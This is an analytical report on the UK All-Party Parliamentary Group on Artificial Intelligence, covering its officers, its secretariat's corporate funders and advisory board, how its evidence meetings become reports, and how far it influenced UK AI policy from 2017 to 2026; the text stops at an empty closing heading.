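# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence since 2017: its influence and limits

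## What the group is, who runs it and who pays for it

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of MPs and members of the House of Lords with an interest in AI policy. It dates from January 2017. Its main activity is holding evidence meetings in Parliament, where invited speakers address a set topic, and it has promised at least six a year in its current programme. A private company, Big Innovation Centre, organises the meetings and publishes the reports. The group cannot make policy or compel anyone to answer it, so it can only have an effect by informing and persuading people who have those powers. There is no known independent evaluation of its work. Most accounts of it come from the group, the company that runs it or people who took part, and they need checking against Parliament's records where those exist.

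### An informal group, not a committee

Westminster has hundreds of all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), on subjects including beer, cats and credit unions. Each needs at least 20 members and has four officers, whose names Parliament publishes in an official register (mySociety, *New on TheyWorkForYou*, 2025). mySociety, a charity that builds websites for following what politicians do, describes the groups as both useful places for discussion and "key sites for lobbying".

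The House of Commons or the House of Lords appoints a select committee, and in the Commons the whole House elects most of the chairs by secret ballot. A select committee can order people to attend and to hand over documents, and the House pays its clerks and specialist staff. It publishes transcripts of its hearings and the written evidence it receives, and by long-standing convention the government replies to its reports within two months. An APPG's members volunteer, and it cannot compel anyone to attend or hand over documents. Parliament lists it in a register but gives it no staff or budget. The group largely decides for itself what record to keep of its meetings, and ministers do not have to reply to its reports.

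### Founding, officers and register status

The group launched in January 2017, after an extraordinary general meeting in 2016, according to *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, Big Innovation Centre's web page about the company's role. The group joined the register on 29 March 2017, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, an unofficial copy of the entry that runs to 30 May 2024. Its registered purpose is to address the economic, social and ethical implications of developing and using AI. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, were the first co-chairs.

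For years the group had far more officers than it has now. According to Parallel Parliament's copy, fifteen of them, from four parties, the crossbenches and the bishops' bench, left on 13 December 2023. The timing suggests they left because of new rules for APPGs that the Commons had adopted that year, including a limit of four officers per group.

The copied entry stops on 30 May 2024 because Parliament dissolved that day for the general election, and APPGs end with the Parliament in which they formed. Metcalfe lost his seat in July. The group re-formed at a meeting on 21 October 2024, and a Big Innovation Centre (2024) brochure from that month lists Allison Gardner, a newly elected Labour MP, as co-chair with Clement-Jones. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes*, which compares each edition of the official register with the one before, lists Gardner as the group's registered contact in June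 2025. The group held its next annual general meeting on 26 January 2026 and was still on the register on 13 April 2026.

Big Innovation Centre's programme for 2026–27, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same two co-chairs, with Dawn Butler (Labour) and Lord Ranger of Northwood (Conservative) as vice-chairs. Two more peers have the courtesy title of honorary vice-chair, which gets round the limit of four officers. The programme also lists 30 other MPs and 13 other peers as members, well over the minimum of 20, but does not show how many of them attend.

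### Two claims about the group's standing

Big Innovation Centre writes in the same programme that the APPG AI "functions as the only permanent, authoritative voice" in Parliament on all AI matters. Almost none of this description matches the register.

The group is not permanent, since it ceased to exist in May 2024 and its members had to set it up again. Groups can also lapse between elections. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation and Responsibility APPG* records a group in a related field that was on the register in December 2025 but had gone by April 2026. The APPG AI is not the only such voice either. Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* describes a group in much the same field that first registered in April 2026. Big Innovation Centre's own page about its wider work, *Driving digital transformation with APPGs*, calls APPGs in general "permanent voices", which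 undercuts the claim that the APPG AI is the only one.

"Authoritative" is the most misleading of these words. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported on the governance of AI in 2023 and 2024, and the Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in 2024. Both committees had the power to take formal evidence and could expect the government to reply. An APPG cannot speak for Parliament. A fairer description of the APPG AI would be a long-running group devoted to AI alone.

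The other claim is on the programme's last page, where Big Innovation Centre describes itself as "appointed by the UK Parliament" to be the group's secretariat, the outside organisation that runs its business. Parliament's paperwork for APPGs suggests that Parliament does not appoint secretariats. The registration form that Policy Connect (2024) published for the health APPG, to which it is secretariat, makes the chair the group's registered contact and lets the group name somebody from outside Parliament to handle enquiries. In the form that Policy Connect (2026) completed after that group's annual meeting, the group itself reports who provides its secretariat and estimates the value of the staff time, and Parliament records the answer. The register also lists Big Innovation Centre's services to the APPG AI as a "benefit in kind", meaning a gift from an outside body, a term nobody would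 use for a parliamentary appointment. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to pay for a place near the group, because it could easily mistake the secretariat for an arm of Parliament.

Big Innovation Centre is a company that calls itself a think tank and refers to its "clients". Professor Birgitte Andersen is its chief executive. The company has been the APPG AI's secretariat since 2017 and is also secretariat to the APPGs on blockchain and digital finance. Its duties for the AI group are the programme, the publications, "advocacy and outreach" and relations with partners, while the politicians chair the meetings and agree the strategy.

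### The money

Parallel Parliament's copy of the register correctly shows no direct financial benefits to the APPG AI. Firms and other organisations support the group indirectly by paying Big Innovation Centre, which supplies it with staff. The table lists those the register has named as paying for the secretariat, using Parallel Parliament's copy up to May 2024 and mySociety's comparisons after that.

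| Period of the entry | Payers named |
|---|---|
| January 2017 – January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| July 2017 – July 2020 (three yearly entries) | None |
| January 2020 – January 2021 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution (BSI), CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
| January 2021 – January 2023 (two yearly entries) | BSI, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
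| January 2023 – January 2025 (two yearly entries) | Brunel University London, BSI, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 – October 2025 | Brunel, BSI, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, AMI Limited, BT, Capgemini, Centre for the Governance of AI, Cognizant, Duolingo, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK, Queen Mary, Santander, Uptitude, WindWorkX |
| January – October 2026 | None |

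Deloitte is the only funder named on every list, although the law firm CMS is too if one counts Olswang, which merged into it in 2017. The regular funders are consultancies, accountants, lawyers and a standards body, which sell advice about AI, or rules for it, more than AI itself. Big technology companies have been less constant. Microsoft and Oracle are on the 2020 list but no later one. None of the lists includes OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the register does not support the suspicion that the leading AI developers fund the group. Barclays and BP, the one bank and the one oil company on the 2017 list, had gone by 2020, although another bank, Santander, joined in 2024. One of the nineteen funders in 2024–25, Innovate UK, is a government agency, so public money was helping to pay for a group that exists to inform Parliament about government policy.

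The sums are modest. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* for February 2026 gives the secretariat's value in 2024–25 as between £90,001 and £91,500. Split equally among nineteen payers, that would be about £4,800 each, but the entry doesn't show that they paid equally. The figure is the estimated value of the service to the group, so it may differ from what Big Innovation Centre received.

The 2024–25 entry expired on 20 October 2025, and the register of 23 February 2026 listed no registrable benefits for the group. A new entry followed on 30 March, nine weeks after the start of the period it covers. According to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* for April, it values the secretariat at £49,501 to £51,000 for 26 January to 20 October 2026. It gives Big Innovation Centre as the source but no longer names the funders behind it. Allowing for the shorter period, the value is about a quarter lower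 than before.

The blank could mean that Big Innovation Centre is carrying the cost itself, or that its backers are still paying and the entry leaves them out. Something like the second happened at the APPG on data centres, whose 2026 entry originally gave only the word "Secretariat" and the dates. According to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* for June, the group amended the entry on 29 May to show that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying the communications firm that runs the group, and the stated value rose from about £25,000 to about £40,000. The APPG AI's entry may have changed in the same way since April. Readers can check the current position in mySociety's *APPG Membership database*, which lists editions of the register up to 23 November 2026.

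Organisations can also pay for closer ties to the group, or could in the past. The 2023–24 programme from Big Innovation Centre (2023) has a page for "APPG AI Sponsors", and a membership leaflet from Big Innovation Centre (2023) offers a "Standard Membership" alongside a free account. On its web page, the secretariat now invites people to become Associates, who get event invitations before the public announcement and a place in the group's directory. The page gives no price for this or for a seat on the advisory board.

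### The advisory board

The advisory board meets four times a year, comments on the group's work and helps the officers set its strategy. In June 2026 it had twenty members. Thirteen came from companies and professional firms, including Meta, BT, Santander, Capgemini, Deloitte and CMS. Four came from Brunel, Queen Mary, Sheffield and Surrey universities. The other three represented BSI; the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy; and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

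The organisations that pay for the secretariat are largely the ones that advise the group. The secretariat's web page lists an earlier board of 24 members, which includes a representative of nearly every organisation that paid in 2024–25. The only clear exception is Hewlett Packard Enterprise. (The register's "AMI Limited" is presumably the board's "AIM Limited".) Thirteen of the twenty organisations on the 2026 board had paid for the secretariat in 2024–25.

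The people who help choose what the group discusses come largely from organisations that have paid for its staff. That is not enough to conclude that board seats are for sale. Meta and the University of Surrey sat on both versions of the board but appear on none of the lists of payers, and an outsider cannot tell whether the payment or the expertise came first. The board also includes two organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which is some evidence that it is not simply an industry club, although company representatives outnumber them by more than six to one.

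### The argument over outside money

Criticism of APPG funding is much older than the 2026 entry and mostly concerns other groups. In 2022 openDemocracy and the *Guardian* found that £13m of the £25m that APPGs had received since 2018 came from private firms. The openDemocracy article names several groups but not the APPG AI. *Byline Times* later complained that when firms pay a secretariat instead of the group, the public cannot see how much each firm gave. This narrower complaint fits the APPG AI rather well.

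The engineering APPG takes cash directly, so its entry in the register lists £5,000 from Thales and £5,000 from Sizewell C, each with a date. The APPG AI's entry for 2024–25 lists nineteen names but gives only one total, so outsiders can't tell how much each paid.

Big Innovation Centre replies on its web page that it and its groups "have always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines", but does not specify which guidelines. The transparency claim has some support, since the Centre publishes the group's membership and advisory board, whereas mySociety, in *What have we learned about APPGs?*, expected to have to request membership lists from groups that had not put them online. The anti-lobbying claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the page, which offers prospective participants "a unique opportunity to impact" the political and regulatory landscape. That may not be lobbying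 under any formal definition, but it is what people who hire lobbyists hope to get.

The better defence is that Parliament gives APPGs no staff, MPs' offices are busy with constituents, and somebody has to book the speakers and write the reports. Outside help is therefore normal. The RSPCA runs the animal welfare group, for example, and Age UK runs the one on older people. The APPG AI's secretariat was not unusually expensive either. Policy Connect's work for the group on assistive technology was worth more than £111,000 in 2024–25. But the need for outside staff is no reason to leave each payer's share undisclosed.

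The rules that the Commons adopted in 2023, which took full effect in 2024, limit each group to four officers and stop any member from being an officer of more than six groups. They also bar foreign governments from providing or paying for a secretariat, but companies may still do both. A group's entry still gives a single value for its secretariat, however many organisations are paying.

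## How an evidence meeting becomes a published report

Most APPG AI publications begin with an evidence meeting, which the chief executive of Big Innovation Centre writes up as a report. Readers can fairly easily check who spoke and roughly what they said, but they will find it much harder to learn why the group invited those speakers or who agreed to the recommendations published in its name.

### The programme and the speakers

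The work starts with an annual programme that gives a date, a topic and a list of questions for each meeting. The secretariat, the politicians and the advisory board all contribute to it. In the APPG AI's 2025–26 programme, each of the four board meetings for 2025 is on the same day as an evidence meeting. The programmes give no details of board meetings beyond their dates, so an outsider cannot tell whether a topic came from a politician, a company or the secretariat.

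The group's plans often change from one year's programme to the next. The 2024–25 programme from Big Innovation Centre listed separate meetings on cybersecurity and data privacy, in March and May 2025, but the group combined them in March. It moved a meeting on autonomous vehicles from June 2025 to 9 March 2026, but the 2026–27 programme from the APPG AI (2026) lists a different topic for that date, AI Growth Zones, where the government wants to speed up the building of data centres. The group also postponed a session on robots in manufacturing by several months, then replaced it with one on Britain's dependence on foreign AI. Both replacements were closer to what ministers were working on, which may explain the changes, but the programme gives no reason.

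The group invites its speakers, and the programmes do not explain how it chooses them. In 2017 it also printed written submissions, including ten for its first meeting. Its 2024 and 2025 reports contain evidence only from speakers.

### In the committee room

Evidence meetings usually take place in a House of Lords committee room from 5.30pm to 7pm, with one or both co-chairs presiding. The APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025) records a full room of more than 70 people for the meeting of 20 January 2025. The talks are short, and Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, mentioned at a meeting in March 2025 that she had six minutes. There were five speakers that night, so talks of that length would have left up to an hour for questions.

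Readers learn least about that hour. The 2017 reports sometimes name a questioner. At the first meeting, for instance, Lord Clement-Jones asked what it meant to say that the UK was in the lead, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University answered by pointing to companies such as DeepMind. The APPG AI's *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025) reduces the whole discussion to eight unattributed themes. One is the worry that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, will replace entry-level staff. An MP could have raised it, or a company on the advisory board, which was due to meet the same day. The group photograph shows sixteen people, including six board members and only three parliamentarians. It is not a complete record of attendance, since Clement-Jones co-chaired the meeting and is not in it, but it suggests that many of those present were not parliamentarians.

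### Writing it up

A rapporteur writes up each meeting. In 2017 this was Niki Iliadis, a researcher at Big Innovation Centre, and by late 2024 it was Birgitte Andersen, its chief executive. The reports list the APPG AI as author and Big Innovation Centre as publisher. They begin with findings and recommendations, followed by each speaker's evidence, a summary of it and short biographies. The findings pages give no sign that the officers or members voted on them.

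Each report also carries a warning that it "exclusively contains crucial discussion elements; not all points are addressed". The same warning appears in the APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), on a meeting from September 2025. So the documents are selections, although the group calls them transcripts, and someone at the secretariat decides which points are crucial. The APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), on the meeting of January 2026, also includes a preface by the rapporteur.

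The reports print the evidence alongside the findings, so readers can see how evidence becomes findings. In the APPG AI's *AI in Science* (2024), Richard Traherne of the consultancy Capgemini makes five requests to help engineering biology. The group repeats three of them in its recommendations, in much the same words: grants, subsidies and tax incentives; people with skills across several sciences; and faster policymaking by regulators and scientists together. It broadened the funding request from engineering biology to "innovative AI projects" in general.

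Other evidence loses its main point when it is summarised. Hugh Eaton, an army reservist who advises the Ministry of Defence, told the January 2025 meeting that keeping a human in the loop for weapons decisions was "noble and good", but asked what would happen against an enemy operating at machine speed and argued that some principles needed revisiting. In its summary of this evidence, the APPG AI recommends ethical guidelines that maintain human oversight, the principle Eaton was questioning. Eaton also complained that the government had given 44 of the 50 recommendations in its AI action plan to one of its smallest departments. The findings reduce this to a line about strengthening central government.

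The reports also contain plainer mistakes. The summary of evidence from Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind misspells his name as "Connor Gryphon" throughout, and Traherne appears as "Trahan". In the same report, the figures in Professor Lord Tarassenko's evidence on medical AI are inconsistent: three approved products, of which two went through the American regulator and 13 through the British one. The APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) opens with the date of a different meeting. None of this is serious alone, but the misspelled names suggest that nobody checked the summaries against the list of speakers in the same document. Recordings are a safer source for quoting speakers, and the group offers them from 2017 onwards through Pavilion, an app that requires an account.

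### The 2017 series

In its first year, the group held seven evidence meetings, wrote a report on each and then published a set of overall findings in December. The meetings covered the meaning of AI, the ethics of automated decisions, the data economy, business models, governance, jobs and skills, and other countries' approaches.

In its findings, the APPG AI (2017) counts 1,309 participants at 15 events, including two dinners and two receptions. The total is based on accepted invitations, so actual attendance may have been lower. The group also counts 45 MPs and seven members of the Lords. It had seven officers from the Lords at the time, so it may not have reached any other peers.

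The APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017) reports 113 participants at the first meeting, on 20 March. Stephen Metcalfe chaired it, and five people gave evidence: Wooldridge, the heads of two start-ups, and executives from PwC and EDF Energy. They distinguished "strong" AI, with the full range of human abilities, from "weak" AI, which does one particular task. Since nearly all existing systems were weak AI, the participants agreed to concentrate on that. In a written submission, Rodolfo Rosini, who ran the start-up Weave.AI, had urged the group to ignore the distinction and plan for where the technology was going, and his advice has aged much better than that decision.

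The group concluded that the opportunities "far outweigh the risks", provided that concerns about employment, inequality and privacy were addressed. Its action points included teaching AI in schools, regulating it sector by sector and setting national standards for sharing patient data.

In July one of the co-chairs, Clement-Jones (2017), gave his own views in *Readiness for AI*. He suggested that companies relying heavily on algorithms should consider ethics advisory boards to check for bias, for example in decisions about loans or insurance. He also wanted a common governance framework for business. It would be voluntary, but companies might have to explain any departure from it. He thought Parliament would have to legislate on who is liable when an AI system performs badly and causes damage.

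The governance meeting on 11 September had a more academic panel, and only two of the eight speakers, Rosini and a Microsoft lawyer, came from companies. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath argued that bias in algorithms comes from the people who make them, and asked for routine audits. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had found a loophole in the GDPR, the European data protection law about to take effect. The law let people contest a decision only if a machine had made it alone, so a company could avoid challenges by adding a human to the process. She proposed extending the right to decisions that were "predominantly" automated, and adding a legal right to an explanation.

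The action points in the APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) include Bryson's audits and Clement-Jones's ethics boards, but not Wachter's amendments. The report also cites several documents from October and November, after the meeting. The secretariat evidently added its own research, so some of the report's content may not have come from the speakers.

### What the group recommended in December 2017

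The APPG AI made one "key recommendation": a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office. The minister would have five objectives:

- produce a plan for using AI to meet the UK's economic and social potential;
- coordinate the new public bodies concerned with AI, such as the Office for AI and the AI Council;
- oversee the use of AI across government and the country;
- keep public faith in the technology high;
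- keep the UK competitive.

The group also made 25 more detailed calls for action, in six policy areas.

| Policy area | Calls for action |
|---|---|
| Data | Write a national charter on using and reusing data; put the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in charge of both data and AI governance; make the planned data trusts responsible for public awareness and trust; make public services a leading user of AI; give the public sector access to private data; research the effects of existing data law |
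| Infrastructure | Guarantee every region good physical and digital infrastructure, including 5G and full fibre; update the cybersecurity strategy; set a target date, such as 2025, for a basic version of AI-ready infrastructure |
| Skills | Add creativity, problem-solving and similar skills to the Industrial Strategy; teach AI at every level of education; fund data-management courses for all ages; create diplomas for computing teachers |
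| Innovation and entrepreneurship | Give smaller firms incentives to adopt AI; have Innovate UK support companies that combine new technologies; invest in growing firms with valuable intellectual property; teach firms to account for intangible assets |
| Trade | Collect examples of successful AI business models; set up an AI trade body within Tech Nation; research tax barriers to trade |
| Accountability | Make organisations accountable for their algorithms' decisions; set a standard for recording how they reach decisions; set up audits of AI; encourage company ethics boards; encourage international collaboration led by industry |

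Most of the list is about growth, and even the data charter was meant to open up more data. The group weakened the tougher proposals from earlier in the year. It replaced Clement-Jones's proposed legislation on liability with a general call for accountability, and Wachter's amendments with a call for more research into data law. It also dropped the call for easier visas that Alex Housley of the start-up Seldon had made in March. The group named a lack of foreign talent as one of two causes of the skills shortage, but none of its four proposals on skills would have brought anyone in from abroad.

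### From general questions to national capability

By 2024 the group had largely moved from general questions about AI to specific uses of it. Its 2024 programme included banking, law firms, smart cities, election deepfakes and scientific research. The 2024–25 programme listed 19 subjects, and the list barely changed the following year, although the meetings planned for 2025 were to cover copyright, defence, insurance and mental health.

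The 2026–27 programme is newly arranged under eight themes: future technologies; infrastructure and sovereignty; geopolitics; the economy and work; public services; law, ethics and safety; the environment; and inclusion. Many of the old subjects remain, including "Culture, Identity & Spiritual Life in the Age of AI". The group's concerns have changed more. In 2017 its speakers described the UK as one of the leading countries in AI, whereas the first question for the meeting of 18 May 2026 was where the country depended most on foreign technology. The group now discusses electricity too. In April 2026 the programme included a joint session with the APPG on fusion energy, partly about whether fusion could one day power data centres.

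### How many speakers came from payers and the board

The organisations that pay for the secretariat and sit on its advisory board also supply many of the witnesses. The table covers four meetings from the period when the register listed nineteen payers. It uses the October 2024 board list for the first two meetings and the list in the 2025–26 programme for the last two.

| Meeting | Evidence givers | From payers or the board | Organisations |
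|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2024, science | 4 | 1 | Capgemini |
| 20 January 2025, government | 6 | 3 | Capgemini, Cognizant, Favom |
| 10 March 2025, cybersecurity and privacy | 5 | 1 | Uptitude |
| 5 June 2025, privacy | 4 | 3 | Deloitte, Osborne Clarke, Santander |
| Total | 19 | 8 | |

All seven organisations paid and had seats on the board. Two of the speakers, Jon Atkin of Favom and Ben Johnson of Uptitude, were board members themselves. So was Tamara Quinn of Osborne Clarke, according to her biography in the APPG AI's report on the June event, though the board list names a colleague of hers instead. The total would be nine if it included Charlotte Deane of UK Research and Innovation, the parent body of Innovate UK, which also paid and had a seat. However, the June event was unusual, a breakfast with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and without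 it the count is five out of fifteen. Four meetings are also a small sample, and the group held others in the same months.

Three of the five speakers at the first meeting in 2017 already came from organisations that the APPG AI thanked as supporters: Oxford's computer science department, PwC and EDF Energy. Parallel Parliament's copy of the register does not list EDF as a payer. None of the eight speakers in September 2017 came from a listed supporter, unless one counts Oxford University as a whole, which employed two of them.

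The count shows that paying organisations got a good deal of the group's attention, but a shared affiliation does not prove that anyone slanted their evidence. Firms that know a lot about AI are likely to join an advisory board on it, and are also obvious choices as speakers. Speakers with no link to the secretariat have interests too, as Google DeepMind plainly does in AI policy. To find a slant, one would have to compare what different speakers asked for and check which requests the group took up.

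Atkin's evidence shows why that comparison would be worth making. He told the January meeting that public procurement shut out small technology firms, and mentioned that a sister company of Favom ran a purchasing scheme to help them. The APPG AI later recommended removing barriers for small firms. That may well be good policy, and Atkin was open about the sister company and about Favom's invitation to join the group. But his biography in the report leaves out his seat on the board, so a reader who skips to the findings would not know that the recommendation matched a board member's business interest.

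Susan Oman, an academic at the University of Sheffield, would also count as affiliated, since Sheffield was on the board by June 2026, though no register entry has listed the university as a payer. The group invited her to its meeting of 18 May 2026, and the university describes her appearance in *Dr Susan Oman gives evidence on AI sovereignty*. Oman argued that decisions about sovereignty should start from how people live and work, and that small firms in Sheffield felt alienated by the government's Sovereign AI initiative.

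Oman was more critical of the AI Skills Hub, a £4.1 million government investment. It launched with 595 courses, of which Skills England, a government agency, had benchmarked only 14, all from American providers. Ministers had promoted free training, but 60% of the courses required payment. The University of Sheffield does not describe any questions from MPs or peers, but it links to a full transcript of Oman's evidence, which readers can compare with the group's own version.

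## How to test the group's effect on UK AI policy

The APPG AI has made so many recommendations that some were bound to resemble later policy, so a resemblance proves little by itself. Four questions help to show whether the group had anything to do with it:

- Did the group make the recommendation before the government settled on the policy?
- Did ministers, officials or a parliamentary committee cite the group?
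- Does something else, such as an official review, explain the policy better?
- Would the government probably have done it anyway?

Timing can rule out influence but not prove it. A citation is the best positive evidence, although a minister may cite the group out of politeness or use its idea without citing it. Whether the government would have acted anyway is always partly guesswork, but it helps to look at what ministers did about ideas the group left out.

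### What became of the 2017 recommendations

The dates are evidence against the group having influenced policy. Lord Henley, then a business minister, gave several of them in the House of Lords on 19 November 2018, and other peers gave more, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of debates. The table also includes the group's own dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | The government commissions a review of AI from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive |
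| March 2017 | The APPG AI holds its first evidence meeting |
| October 2017 | Hall and Pesenti publish their review |
| November 2017 | The Budget announces a national retraining scheme, and the industrial strategy makes AI and data one of four "grand challenges" |
| December 2017 | The APPG AI publishes its findings for the year |
| April 2018 | The Lords Select Committee on AI reports, and the government publishes its AI Sector Deal, worth about £950 million |
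| June 2018 | The government replies to the Lords committee |

The group's findings came too late to prompt the main announcements, and the APPG AI did not claim that they had. It treated the new Office for AI, AI Council and Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as already decided. Its meetings earlier in the year could have informed Hall and Pesenti while they were still working on their review, but nothing in the 2018 debate suggests that they did.

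The group could still hope to influence what the ethics centre did. It wanted the centre to oversee both data and AI, and to set up audits of companies' algorithms as a "watchdog". By November 2018 Henley was saying the centre would advise on the governance of both data and AI. But the industrial strategy had already put the two into a single grand challenge, so a centre confined to data would have been odd. The watchdog was the more distinctive request, and it was missing from the plans. Baroness Rock, who had sat on the Lords committee, listed the centre's three functions as analysing risks and opportunities, setting out best practice and advising on the need for action.

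The skills proposals did no better. The group wanted the retraining scheme to fund courses in data management, but the scheme itself was already in the Budget. Lord Janvrin, one of the group's officers, told the Lords that retraining had been a major recommendation of a 2015 report on digital skills. The group also asked ministers to add creativity and problem-solving to their skills plans. Almost a year later, Lord Clement-Jones complained that the Department for Education still seemed to have a limited understanding of why creative and critical thinking mattered.

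The government acted on an idea that the group had heard but left out of its findings. A witness called for easier visas in March 2017, and by November 2018 ministers had doubled the number of visas for exceptional talent to 2,000 a year. Ministers evidently had other sources of advice on what the AI industry needed.

Only the group's key recommendation, a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, passes the timing test easily. On 20 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan became Minister for AI, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet. The post closely matches the one the group had asked for eight and a half years earlier. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, records the appointment.

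The match is less impressive in light of the other three questions. The committee attributed the appointment to the importance a new prime minister's government placed on AI, and did not mention the group. Narayan had already been a junior AI minister in the science department, so only his rank and where he worked changed in 2026. AI had become far more important in the meantime, which is reason enough for a prime minister to put a senior minister in charge of it.

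The idea was not the group's alone, either. Lord Suri, who was not one of its officers, called for a "dedicated Minister" in the 2018 debate. Clement-Jones opened and closed that debate without mentioning the proposal, although it had been his group's main request less than a year before. The group proposed a sensible idea early, but there is no sign that it kept pressing for it or that anyone in government took the idea from the group.

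### Who got the credit

The 2018 debate is also a good place to look for citations. It lasted about three and a half hours, and the speakers included four people whom the group listed as officers in 2017: Clement-Jones, Janvrin, Lord Holmes and the Bishop of Oxford. No speaker, including the minister, mentioned the group. The government's policy papers may still cite it, but if the group had shaped those papers, its officers had an obvious opportunity to say so.

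The Lords committee was better known than the group, and so more likely to be praised. It had spent nine months on its inquiry, received some 225 written submissions, held 22 sessions with witnesses and made 74 recommendations. The group was one of many that had sent it evidence. The government took the committee seriously enough to send a minister to answer for its reply, which Clement-Jones called "a mixed scorecard".

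The Hall–Pesenti review is the best single explanation for the policies of 2017 and 2018, ahead of the Lords committee and well ahead of the group. Ministers had commissioned the review themselves, and it came out before both the Lords report and the group's findings. Clement-Jones had set out the committee's work under five themes, but Henley organised his answer around the review's four main recommendations, which covered access to data, skills, research and the uptake of AI.

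The group is also missing from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' 2026 list of earlier parliamentary work on AI. That omission is weaker evidence, because it was a list of committees.

### The same people in several places

The best argument for the group's influence is that several of its members have held more powerful posts. The overlap with the Lords committee was especially large. Clement-Jones chaired both, and Holmes and the Bishop of Oxford sat on the committee while they were officers of the group. Rock, who had also served on the committee, became a vice-chair of the group in 2022, four years after the committee reported.

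This makes the group's own effect very hard to isolate. For example, Clement-Jones proposed in a July 2017 article that companies should have ethics advisory boards. The group adopted the proposal later that year, and in 2018 he told the Lords that his committee saw "a strong potential role" for such boards. The group may have persuaded the committee, or he may have taken his own opinion to both. He would probably have chaired the committee with much the same views if the group had never existed. Better evidence would be an idea that someone other than Clement-Jones first brought to the group, and that later appeared in the committee's report with a reference to the group.

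The Commons had a similar overlap. In January 2023 its science committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI, and Stephen Metcalfe, a member, declared that he co-chaired the group. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he told the witnesses that he had started the group in 2016 partly because AI might take his constituents' jobs, but that this had not really happened yet. The eight other members present included Carol Monaghan, whom the register listed as a vice-chair of the group, and Dawn Butler, who became one a year later. Only Metcalfe made a declaration, so a reader of the transcript would underestimate the connection.

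Those three MPs may well have asked better questions because of what they learned at the group's meetings. That would be a real benefit, and informing parliamentarians is the group's main purpose. But it would be almost impossible to detect in a transcript, and an MP who joins an AI group probably already knows and cares about the subject.

The same problem arises with Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer who became the minister for AI in 2023, shortly after serving as a vice-chair of the group. Parallel Parliament gives 22 February 2023 as the date he both became a vice-chair and left, which probably means that he appeared in only one edition of the register. An interest in AI would have made him a natural choice for both jobs, which is a simpler explanation than the group placing him in government. His time as an officer was also so short that it can hardly have formed his views.

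Liam Byrne and Alex Sobel, who were also on the group's membership list for February 2024, now chair committees that took up AI in 2026. Byrne chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The list does not show whether or how often either man attended the group's meetings.

### Access to ministers and regulators

Personal contacts give the group access to ministers. On 26 February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, then a junior technology minister, met the group to discuss the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation. The APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024) records the meeting, but the group calls it a "creative transcript", so it may not give his exact words. Bhatti said he had seen Metcalfe and volunteered to come. He also congratulated the group on "thinking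 about AI in 2016", but guests often offer such praise, and he did not credit the group with any policy.

The government had published its response twenty days earlier, so the group was commenting on a decision ministers had already made. Ten people put points to Bhatti. Four were politicians, and the other six were members of the group's advisory board from BT, Cognizant, BSI, EY, Queen Mary and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Only BSI and EY were on the register's list of payers at the time, although the other four joined it in October. A seat on the board could therefore bring a conversation with a minister, which has some value even if it leads to nothing.

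They did not use it to ask for lighter rules. Zoe Webster of BT wanted mandatory reporting by AI developers, and wanted the government to make the voluntary commitments from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety binding sooner. She said that suppliers trying to sell AI to BT often struggled to answer basic questions about it, and that small firms would find this harder still. Sarah Reynolds of EY asked how people harmed by AI would get redress. David Leslie of Queen Mary wanted strict rules on transparency and accountability for organisations as a whole, leaving engineers free to innovate. Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant wanted the government to work with the private sector to adopt AI faster, a request closer to his company's business.

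Clement-Jones asked how regulators could enforce a voluntary system. Bhatti answered that the government would bring in binding measures eventually, "but that time is not now". He told Leslie that he could not put some principles ahead of others, and told Reynolds that liability was still under discussion. By the group's own account, he did not promise to change anything. Clement-Jones saw "signs of movement" in the government's response, but that document was finished before the meeting.

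The group also arranged a briefing with four regulators in June 2026. Regulators write and enforce guidance, so they could act on what they heard without a new law. But the briefing does not seem to have attracted any press coverage, and without a record of what the regulators said or did afterwards, it is evidence only that the group had access to them.

Select committees get a different kind of access. Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September 2026. In a reply dated a week later, Narayan (2026) said he looked forward to meeting the committee in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses for a single afternoon, 13 October, none of whom had to pay for a secretariat to attend. They were policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, followed by the director of the AI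 Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, and the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office.

### What other people say about the group

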